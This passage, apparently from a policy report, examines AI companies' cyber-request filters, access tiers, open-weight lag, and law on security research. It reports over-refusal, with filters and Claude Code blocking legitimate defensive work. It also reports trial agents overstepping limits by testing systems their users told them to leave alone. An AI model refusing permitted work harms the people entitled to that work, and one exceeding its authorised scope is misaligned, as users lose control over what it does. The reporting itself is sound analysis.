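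If attackers are rare, even a filter that is usually right will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. For example, if 100 of 100,000 security requests came from attackers, a filter that blocked 95% of those and 5% of the rest would stop 95 malicious requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. About 98% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. If the company loosened the filter so that it blocked only 1% of legitimate requests and 70% of malicious ones, wrongful refusals would fall to 999, but 30 malicious requests would get through instead of five. These rates are invented because neither company publishes its own, but any filter faces this trade-off.

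In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that no company it knew of yet had the safeguards needed to release a model like Mythos Preview, and called making them strong and precise enough "a major challenge". When it launched Claude Fable 5 to the public that month, it deliberately made the filters cautious. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said that some legitimate security work might be routed away from the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

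Researchers have complained that the filters block defensive work. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code to help explain a malicious program that targeted Claude Code users. The agent refused and pointed to the verification programme. The request was defensive, but an explanation of how a program steals passwords could also help someone build another one, so there was a reason to refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

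OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red users could access, completed 95%.

OpenAI chose requests that it would want to refuse from most people and left out the everyday work that Blue is meant for, so these figures don't mean that 98.5% of refusals are mistakes. They do show that Blue gives an individual almost no help with the most dangerous requests. They also suggest that much of what OpenAI holds back is permission rather than skill, because the restricted model did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws.

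The reverse-engineering study by Spence and colleagues provides better evidence of wrongful refusals. The public GPT-6 Astra refused many of the study's tasks, although none involved building an exploit. In RAND's trial, half of the people who had AI were also refused at least once. A professional who is refused can usually tell that the work is legitimate, and can apply for access. A beginner may conclude that the question was improper or that there was nothing to find.

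### Checking the person instead

If the wording of a request can't reveal its purpose, a company can check who is making it. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares this with the identity checks that US law requires of banks. A bank confirms who a customer is before opening an account and learns what kind of business to expect from them. A large transfer that is normal for a car dealer might be suspicious from a student. Similarly, a request to develop an exploit is more suspicious from an anonymous account opened that morning than from a testing firm with signed contracts.

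Identity checks work partly by deterring misuse, since someone who has handed over a passport is easier to trace. They are a poor guide to what a person will do later, so OpenAI and Anthropic also monitor how approved customers use the models. The checks also make an approved account worth stealing. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to protect their accounts with a physical security key since September 2026, and Anthropic is tightening its login rules for Defense Access from 15 December.

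Accidents are a separate problem. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, most of the people with an agent went outside the agreed limits. The researchers already knew who they were and had authorised the test, so an identity check would not have prevented this. OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from the model's own misbehaviour as well as from malicious users. It advises customers to run such models in isolated environments, specify which systems they may access, and add a second automatic check on risky actions. Security teams can take these precautions, but beginners may not know how.

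### The case for giving defenders a head start

When a much stronger tool for finding flaws appears, defenders need more time to use it than attackers do. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to find as many flaws as possible, repair them without breaking anything, and then wait for users to install the repairs. If everyone gets the tool on the same day, the attacker is likely to be ready first.

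Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release after the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to build equally capable models before long, and wanted the organisations responsible for the affected software to have access first. By early June, the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, CyberScoop reported.

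Mozilla used an early version of the model to fix flaws in Firefox before the public had any model of that strength. This is good evidence that early access gives defenders a head start, although the number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety. Google, Apple and Microsoft are in a similar position with much of their own software, since they can write a patch and send it to most users automatically.

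Withholding a model also gives its maker time to improve the filters. Anthropic planned to test its new safeguards on a less dangerous model and learn from their mistakes before releasing anything like Mythos Preview. Six months later, Anthropic offered models of that class to approved individuals through its verification programme, with limits on what they could do.

The argument for giving chosen defenders a head start is weaker if they are the wrong ones. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting GPT-6 Cyber is practical, but points out that the large companies with access depend on open-source projects that lack their budgets. If one of those companies uses its head start to run an automated search and finds 50 flaws in a volunteer's project, the volunteer has to repair them.

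### The case for opening access widely

OpenAI replied to Glasswing in the same month with *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the models to a few selected organisations. Its main argument is that criminals can already do real harm with weaker models, so keeping the best ones from most defenders mainly slows the defence. It also argues that a country's security depends on many kinds of defender, including local governments, financial institutions and software providers, so the benefits of these tools should be spread widely.

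The firewall attacks in early 2026 support the first point. The attacker relied on weak passwords and ordinary commercial AI, so withholding Mythos Preview would not have protected any of the victims. Access to it might not have helped them either, because they needed stronger passwords.

OpenAI acknowledges that small hospitals, school districts and water utilities often couldn't run a powerful security model themselves. It plans to reach them through intermediaries, such as firms that manage security for many clients, and in August it expanded a program for these partners (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)). Anthropic similarly lets an approved firm apply to use Claude on a customer's systems, provided the firm's own staff run the model and review the results before the customer sees them.

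A village charity would probably benefit more from an intermediary than from direct access. It can get a list of possible flaws but struggles to find someone to check it, and the intermediary supplies that person. The charity still has to pay for the service, and a security firm may prefer larger clients.

Independent researchers have the strongest complaint about limits on access. They have found many important flaws without a company's support, and some would rather not give an AI company their passport or a record of unfinished work. When Glasswing began, almost none of them could use the best model. Axios reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and a lone researcher could not compete with them.

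That complaint has been weaker since October, because individuals can now apply for Defense Access. They still can't apply for the tier that covers developing exploits, even though an exploit is often the most convincing proof that a flaw is real, and maintainers who have seen too many false reports increasingly ask for proof. Defense Access does cover validating flaws, but validating a flaw isn't clearly separate from building an exploit for it, and Anthropic warns that its filters may still block some permitted work.

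Much useful work needs no special access. Otto found the WordPress plugin flaw with two free models. Anthropic lets all its users look for flaws in their own source code, so the maintainers of a small project can check their code before an outsider does.

Wide access also does nothing for the shortage of people who can check findings. Giving Mythos Preview to ten times as many people would not give curl's maintainers any more time to review what they find. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have recognised this. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) described a shift from finding flaws towards automating the whole process of patching them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software. However, the credits pay for running a model and can't be used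 to hire more people.

### Does restriction matter if open-weight models catch up?

A third camp thinks the debate will soon be moot because anyone can run a published open-weight model on their own machines, where no company can verify their identity, filter their requests or close their account. Restrictions would then bind only people who choose to obey them. OpenAI itself says in its plan that AI with strong hacking skills will almost certainly become available worldwide.

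Open-weight models are already useful for this work. Madhavapeddy used one to find the OCaml flaw from a rough description, and Yu and colleagues chose one for their trial partly because it rarely refused requests. If Claude or GPT keeps refusing a researcher's requests, the researcher has a reason to switch to an open-weight model.

Attackers' behaviour so far suggests that restrictions on the leading models still have some value. The firewall attacker, the ransomware seller and the ShinyHunters affiliates all used commercial services even though capable open-weight models were available. They presumably found the commercial models better or easier to use, and using them left evidence that investigators could follow. However, these cases are a biased sample, because an attacker who used only open-weight models might never be reported.

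If strict filters drive both researchers and criminals to models that nobody monitors, AI companies lose their best source of information about misuse. A company may therefore do better to allow and monitor some ambiguous work than to refuse everything that looks suspicious.

Whether a temporary restriction is worthwhile depends on how much defenders get done before it stops working. Similarly, a lock that a burglar can open in ten minutes is useful if the police arrive in five, but not if the owner is away for a week.

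### How much can defenders do in the time?

A flaw is closed in time if

time to find it + time to repair it + time to install the repair < lag

where the lag is how long attackers must wait for an open-weight model as good as the restricted one. In July 2026 AISI put the lag at four to seven months, or roughly 120 to 210 days.

If a software maker takes the customary 90 days to repair a flaw, and its users then take 43 days to install the patch, the median time for organisations to patch a flaw completely in Verizon's data, the process takes 133 days, not counting the time spent finding the flaw. If open-weight models take seven months to catch up, defenders have about 11 weeks to find it. If catching up takes four months, defenders will be almost two weeks late even if they find the flaw immediately. If Valsorda is right that it takes only one to three months, nearly every repair that follows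 the customary timetable will be late.

Repairs often go worse than in this example. In Verizon's data, organisations had not fully patched most of the flaws that attackers were using. By 22 May, six weeks after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them from Anthropic's search of open-source projects. At that pace, fixing the rest would take about two years. The pace has probably risen since, because many of the reports were new and repairs take time, but the count leaves out suspected flaws still waiting for review.

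Browsers do much better. If Mozilla needs three weeks to repair a flaw and most copies of Firefox update within another two, the whole process takes 35 days, much less than even a short lag. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why the same restriction can be very valuable for a browser and nearly worthless for an old router whose maker has stopped issuing updates.

A patch can reveal the flaw it repairs, which can make things worse for people who don't install it. Defenders could answer that an open-weight model would have revealed the flaw within months anyway. That is a fair reply for people who update late, but the head start may only expose those who never update to attack sooner.

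The lag is uncertain. AISI inferred it from test scores, and an open-weight model can match a closed one on short tasks while falling far behind on long ones. In the reverse-engineering tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did far worse than GPT-6 Astra, although it costs so little that it may not represent the best open-weight models. If the lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, AISI's estimate implies that an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026, which would mean the original head start is over.

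By then, however, approved defenders had newer models. If the companies keep vetting users each time they release a stronger model, defenders stay several months ahead for as long as the lag lasts, and can look for flaws that last year's model missed. This helps maintainers who check their software with every new model, but a company that hasn't installed an update since 2023 falls further behind.

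AI companies have little control over how fast their competitors publish models, but they can help speed up repairs. In the 133-day example, cutting the repair time from 90 days to 30 would gain two months, as much as delaying every open-weight developer by two months. Faster repairs would also keep helping after the restriction ended. Paying for patches and for people to check them is therefore at least as important to the head-start argument as deciding who gets the model.

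### When the government decides

Governments can override a company's decision about who may use its models. On 12 June 2026 the White House barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, which frustrated security and technology firms that had come to rely on them. By October Anthropic was offering newer versions of both. The episode shows that defenders who rely on one restricted model risk suddenly losing access to it.

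The US government may also influence which models are released. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He doesn't name the models or his sources, so outsiders can't judge whether those decisions were sensible.

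The sharpest dispute, in December 2026, was about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and private messages secret. It concerns specialists testing unreleased models and has little to do with what a beginner can do with a coding agent. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

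In a joint statement with OpenAI published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause, and three days later the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for one (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

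If the request was made, the best reason for it is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress of its own. A pause would leave less research to steal and give everyone else more time to switch to the newer standards.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued against slowing down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues chiefly that attempts to break cryptography make it trustworthy, because users have reason to rely on a method only after capable people have tried hard to defeat it and failed. Goldwasser favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. By the companies' own account, two of them found weaknesses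 independently within months, which supports this view.

Both sides want defenders to act before attackers do, but they disagree about whether more research would help. Pausing research protects against theft of the findings, but a rival could still make the same discovery independently, and defenders might not learn which methods are weakest. Continuing it carries a real risk of leaks, as the PHP case showed with far simpler secrets.

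Repairs also take much longer here. Nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics itself, so every affected product has to switch to a different method. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have fewer engineers and more old equipment, so a head start of four to seven months would cover only the beginning of their work.

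## What does the law allow a non-expert to do, and what does it ask of manufacturers?

In the United States, people can usually study a device they own, but they risk committing a crime if they deliberately look at other people's data on the maker's server. US prosecutors have a policy of not charging good-faith researchers. The UK has no equivalent protection, and the one its government has planned would exclude almost everyone. Manufacturers selling in the EU must now report flaws that attackers are using. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and repair flaws, but only while they support the product.

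### Breaking a digital lock

Manufacturers often encrypt a device's software or add a check that stops owners from reading or changing it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, generally makes it illegal to bypass such locks on copyrighted works, including software. The ban applies even to someone who never infringes the copyright, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*. An owner could therefore break the law by unlocking their own vacuum, before finding any flaw.

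The law's ban on circumventing copyright protection systems has some permanent exemptions, including one for security testing. According to the Library of Congress' *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), the Librarian of Congress can add others for three years at a time if evidence shows that the ban will probably interfere with lawful uses.

Two of the temporary exemptions matter most to device owners. One covers diagnosing, maintaining or repairing consumer devices, and appears in the official list on a renewal form from the repair company iFixit. The other covers good-faith security research. Under the wording quoted in *DMCA Exemptions* (Durusau, 2018), the researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. Neither condition concerns qualifications or tools, so a beginner with a coding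 agent should have the same protection as a professional.

Researchers used to lose this exemption if they broke any other law along the way. The Copyright Office dropped that condition in 2021, according to GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021). The exemption still doesn't cover distributing tools for breaking digital locks, so an owner can rely on it to unlock a vacuum and find a flaw, but not to give the unlocking program to other owners.

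Adding a feature is harder to fit under the exemptions for research and repair. Driving a vacuum with a game controller is neither, so an owner who had to break a digital lock to do it would need a different exemption. Section 1201 does not apply if the device has no lock or the owner can do the work without bypassing it.

The current exemptions run until October 2027, and their renewal is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and plans to recommend keeping all but one of the exemptions without further argument. Four of the petitions were for security research, according to the September 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a weekly bulletin from Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for people who report flaws. Supporters of new or wider exemptions had to submit evidence by 7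 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March.

The contested exemption is for repairing medical devices. Manufacturers had already challenged it in court, but a federal appeals court rejected their challenge on 1 September, ruling that the Librarian of Congress had acted reasonably, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). The exemption's supporters must now make their case to the Copyright Office again. Defending even a well-established exemption can therefore take years, which is easier for a trade association than for a hobbyist.

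### Getting into someone else's computer

The main US law against computer intrusion, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission or go beyond the permission they have. Since May 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the act, according to its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. To qualify, people must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. Someone who threatened to publish a flaw unless the maker paid would not meet the last condition.

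The policy is only a promise about how prosecutors will use their discretion. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) cites legal experts who warn that a defendant can't rely on it in court and that it doesn't prevent civil lawsuits. A company can generally sue under the CFAA if it lost at least $5,000. The money it spends repairing a flaw may count towards that, so reporting the flaw could expose a researcher to a lawsuit.

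Many products also come with terms of use that forbid reverse engineering. An owner who breaks them may lose their account or be sued for breach of contract, but is unlikely to face criminal charges for that alone. Under the 2022 policy, federal prosecutors decline most cases in which the only offence is exceeding what a contract allows (Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022)). In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao and Sellars (2025) think that researchers still face risks from section 1201, the CFAA and contracts, but that people now understand those risks better and some have shrunk considerably.

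Coding agents raise a new question about who is accessing a system. A US appeals court gave a first answer on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on a user's behalf. The court found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its servers, because the user who directs an agent is the one accessing the site. The August issue of Disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out that, as a result, the user can't blame the tool and the toolmaker does not take on the user's liability.

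The ruling was preliminary and covers only the CFAA and the similar California law. It concerned an agent doing what its user had asked. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, agents often tested systems that their users had told them to leave alone. The court did not have to decide whether a user in that position has "intentionally" accessed those systems. A beginner who set no limits would probably have a weaker excuse than one who set clear limits that the agent ignored.

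### When strangers' data arrives

Suppose an American owner asks a coding agent to work out how their pet feeder communicates with its maker's server. The agent requests the feeder's latest photo from the server and receives photos from other people's kitchens. The table shows how the legal position probably changes as the agent proceeds.

| What the owner does | Whose computer | Likely position in the US |
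|---|---|---|
| Reads the software on the feeder | The owner's | Lawful if there is no lock to break, or if an exemption applies |
| Asks the server for their own photo | The maker's | Within the access they were given, though the terms of use may forbid unofficial apps |
| Receives strangers' photos | The maker's | Probably no crime, because they did not intend it |
| Asks for more strangers' photos | The maker's | Possibly a crime, because they now know the data is not theirs |

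The important change is between the last two rows. Owning the feeder gives the owner no rights over the server, and the research exemption to section 1201 requires permission from the server's operator. After the first unexpected result, the owner can no longer call the next request an accident. A second request made only to confirm the flaw might still count as good-faith research under the prosecutors' policy, but the owner would be relying on the prosecutors' discretion.

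A careful person stops the agent straight away, because it may keep collecting photos. They write down when it happened, what they asked for and what kind of data came back. They don't share the photos they have, and they don't open more to see how many customers the flaw affected, since the maker can check that in its own records. Then they report the flaw to the maker privately and ask what to do with the data they received.

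Some makers publish a disclosure policy that permits people to test certain systems and promises not to sue those who follow the rules. An owner who reads it before starting may find that it also covers the server. In July 2026, US, UK, Dutch and Japanese agencies published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which advises makers on how to set up such a policy and includes a model promise not to sue people who make a good-faith effort to comply. If the maker doesn't reply, the owner can report the flaw to the US cyber agency CISA. The agency checks whether the flaw seems real and whether anyone has already reported it, then works on it with the maker, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

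If the strangers live in other countries, US law might not be the only law that applies. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) warns in its guide for security researchers that work affecting people abroad can create legal risks there. Azdoufal, for example, reached vacuums in many countries.

### The UK and the European Union

A British owner in the same position has less protection. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. In 2025, the Home Office began inviting reports of flaws in its own systems, but experts warned that people who followed its instructions could still face prosecution, according to Digital Watch's *UK Home Office’s new vulnerability reporting policy creates legal risks*.

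In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a legal defence for researchers who meet "certain safeguards" (CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister* (2025)). The government included the reform in its plans for a National Security Bill in May 2026. Soon afterwards, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the details, that the protection would be very narrow. It would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, which about 300 people hold, 0.4% of the industry's workforce. They would also have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they couldn't confirm it was real.

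Neither the pet feeder's owner nor most professionals would meet the accreditation requirement. Researchers would also have to do the tests personally, and the proposal doesn't address whether a test run by an AI agent counts. The government worries that a broad defence could protect criminals. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands and Belgium have less restrictive laws and have reported no difficulty prosecuting criminals. The Home Office says it is still refining the plan.

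Some members of the House of Lords have proposed adding a clause to a separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would only require the government to report within a year on whether researchers need a defence. By 3 September the committee had sat twice that month without reaching it, according to *Policy Pulse*.

The EU has no single safe harbour, so an owner's position depends on the country. Portugal enacted one with Decree-Law 125/2025 in December 2025, which exempts good-faith research from punishment if the researcher meets conditions such as reporting the flaw promptly. A draft that Latvia published in July 2026 would let people test the systems of important service providers if they do only what is necessary to find, verify and report a flaw, and don't overload the system or endanger its data. The provider would then have to repair the flaw and notify the authorities.

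Disclose.io objects that the Latvian draft bases protection on outcomes, regardless of intent. Even a careful researcher would lose protection if a fragile system crashed. This is a particular problem for beginners, who can't easily predict what an agent's test will do to somebody else's server. But a rule based only on intent would do little for the customers of a service that a well-meaning beginner had knocked offline. As a compromise, Disclose.io suggests counting harm against researchers unless they can show that they acted in good faith.

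The draft also leaves Latvia's criminal law unchanged, so a court might not accept the government's view that such research is legal. In June, Latvian police had opened a criminal case against a security expert who publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company.

### State AI laws and security research

Newer American laws regulate AI developers, and some security researchers worry that the laws will make AI models less likely to help with their work. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten bills in seven states. Four of them, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, were law when it appeared in August, and none of the other six appears to have become law since. The bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, and most of them include cyberattacks among those risks. They neither create offences for researchers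 nor provide a safe harbour for authorised research that uses AI.

State laws and bills differ in whether their wording could cover authorised security tests. Michigan's bill, which has not passed, would have developers plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", with no exception for tests the system's owner has agreed to. The laws in California, Illinois and New York are narrower because they concern attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That excludes tests in which a person directs each step, but could still include an agent working alone on an authorised test. Connecticut excludes authorised tests by defining a cyberattack as access without permission.

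These definitions apply only to disasters. The California, Illinois and New York laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than any ordinary test of a gadget causes. Disclose.io worries that developers can't tell in advance which request might lead to a disaster, so they may restrict everything that looks like hacking. The laws give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests and little reason to check whether the user has permission.

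Nobody appears to have measured such an effect, and Disclose.io itself calls it an inference. AI companies were refusing security requests before these laws existed, so the refusals that researchers complain about are not evidence of it. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Someone could test for it by sending models the same authorised tasks before and after that date. But the companies also change their models and filters for other reasons, so a rise in refusals would not prove that the laws caused it.

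### What manufacturers have to do

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Its first major duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now tell the authorities when attackers are using a flaw in one of their products, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a patch ready.

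The reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack, which can happen through a customer's complaint or a news story, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But manufacturers don't have to tell the authorities about a flaw that only a researcher has found. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused the Romo flaw, so a manufacturer might not have to report a similar discovery today. The reporting website did not accept voluntary reports when it opened in September.

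Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to consider security during design and deal with flaws throughout a product's supported life, and independent assessors will have to check some especially sensitive products before they go on sale (Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*). A compliance guide, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, adds that manufacturers need a channel for receiving reports, a disclosure policy and a support period of at least five years. For the pet feeder's owner, this should mean somewhere to send the report and a manufacturer legally required to act on it.

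The UK requires less of manufacturers. Its rules for consumer smart devices, in force since April 2024, ban default passwords that are the same on every device or easy to guess. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates, but they can choose how long that is.

The United States has no comparable law for products in general. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) requires federal agencies to publish a disclosure policy, but it does not apply to private manufacturers. In July 2026 the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend a similar duty to some government contractors. The Senate's version did not include this, and an almost identical proposal failed two years earlier. The joint guide from CISA and its foreign partners is only advice.

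Official reporting has its own risk, because it gives authorities a collection of flaws that may not have been repaired yet. The EU's system lets national response teams delay passing on a report on security grounds. In Germany, a draft law from July 2026 would have the national cyber agency pass flaws, including zero-days, to the foreign intelligence service, according to German press reports cited by *Policy Pulse*. Some researchers would probably stop reporting flaws if they thought their reports might help spies break into systems.

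### Should makers carry the burden?

The main argument for regulating manufacturers is that they can fix a problem once for everyone. Suppose a company has sold 200,000 pet feeders, and checking and repairing its server costs $100,000, or 50 cents per feeder. If every owner spent $20 to have an agent examine their feeder, they would spend $4 million and still be unable to repair the server. The manufacturer also has the source code, knows how the product is supposed to work and earned money from selling it.

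Requiring manufacturers to fix flaws also has a more lasting effect than restricting tools, because a repaired flaw stays repaired even when attackers get better models. Relying on users is even less promising than restricting tools, since many never install updates.

These arguments are weaker for small manufacturers, which may not have a security engineer. A legal duty to handle reports would not protect them from the large numbers of false reports that maintainers already receive. The duties also work only if someone enforces them, and a seller that ships cheap gadgets from abroad under a new name every year may be hard to find when someone discovers a flaw.

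The most serious objection is that old products stay exposed. Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the EU's reporting duty covers products that were on sale before the Act applies in full. That duty continues after support ends, but the duty to repair flaws lasts only for the support period and generally won't apply to products that reached the market before December 2027. Makers also don't have to search their old product lines for flaws. If somebody buys a feeder in 2028 with five years of support and uses it for ten, it could go without repairs for the last five. If attackers used a flaw in it in 2035, the maker would have to tell the authorities within a day but would not have to fix it. If the maker had gone out of business, there might be nobody to report the flaw.

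Coding agents could make this worse by drawing attackers to obscure old devices, but they could also help owners repair abandoned products themselves. In the United States, the repair exemption may allow this work, but distributing lock-breaking tools is banned, so a skilled owner can't legally share the program that unlocks the device. Each owner would have to break the lock separately, perhaps with an agent's help, and a mistake could leave the device useless.

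Lawmakers could instead require makers to unlock a product when they stop supporting it, so that volunteers could publish repairs for everyone. This would help popular devices that have enthusiasts willing to repair them. It would also make the software easier for attackers to read, and most owners of an old pet feeder would never hear that a repair existed. Those owners would be safer disconnecting the feeder from the internet, if it still works without its maker's server.
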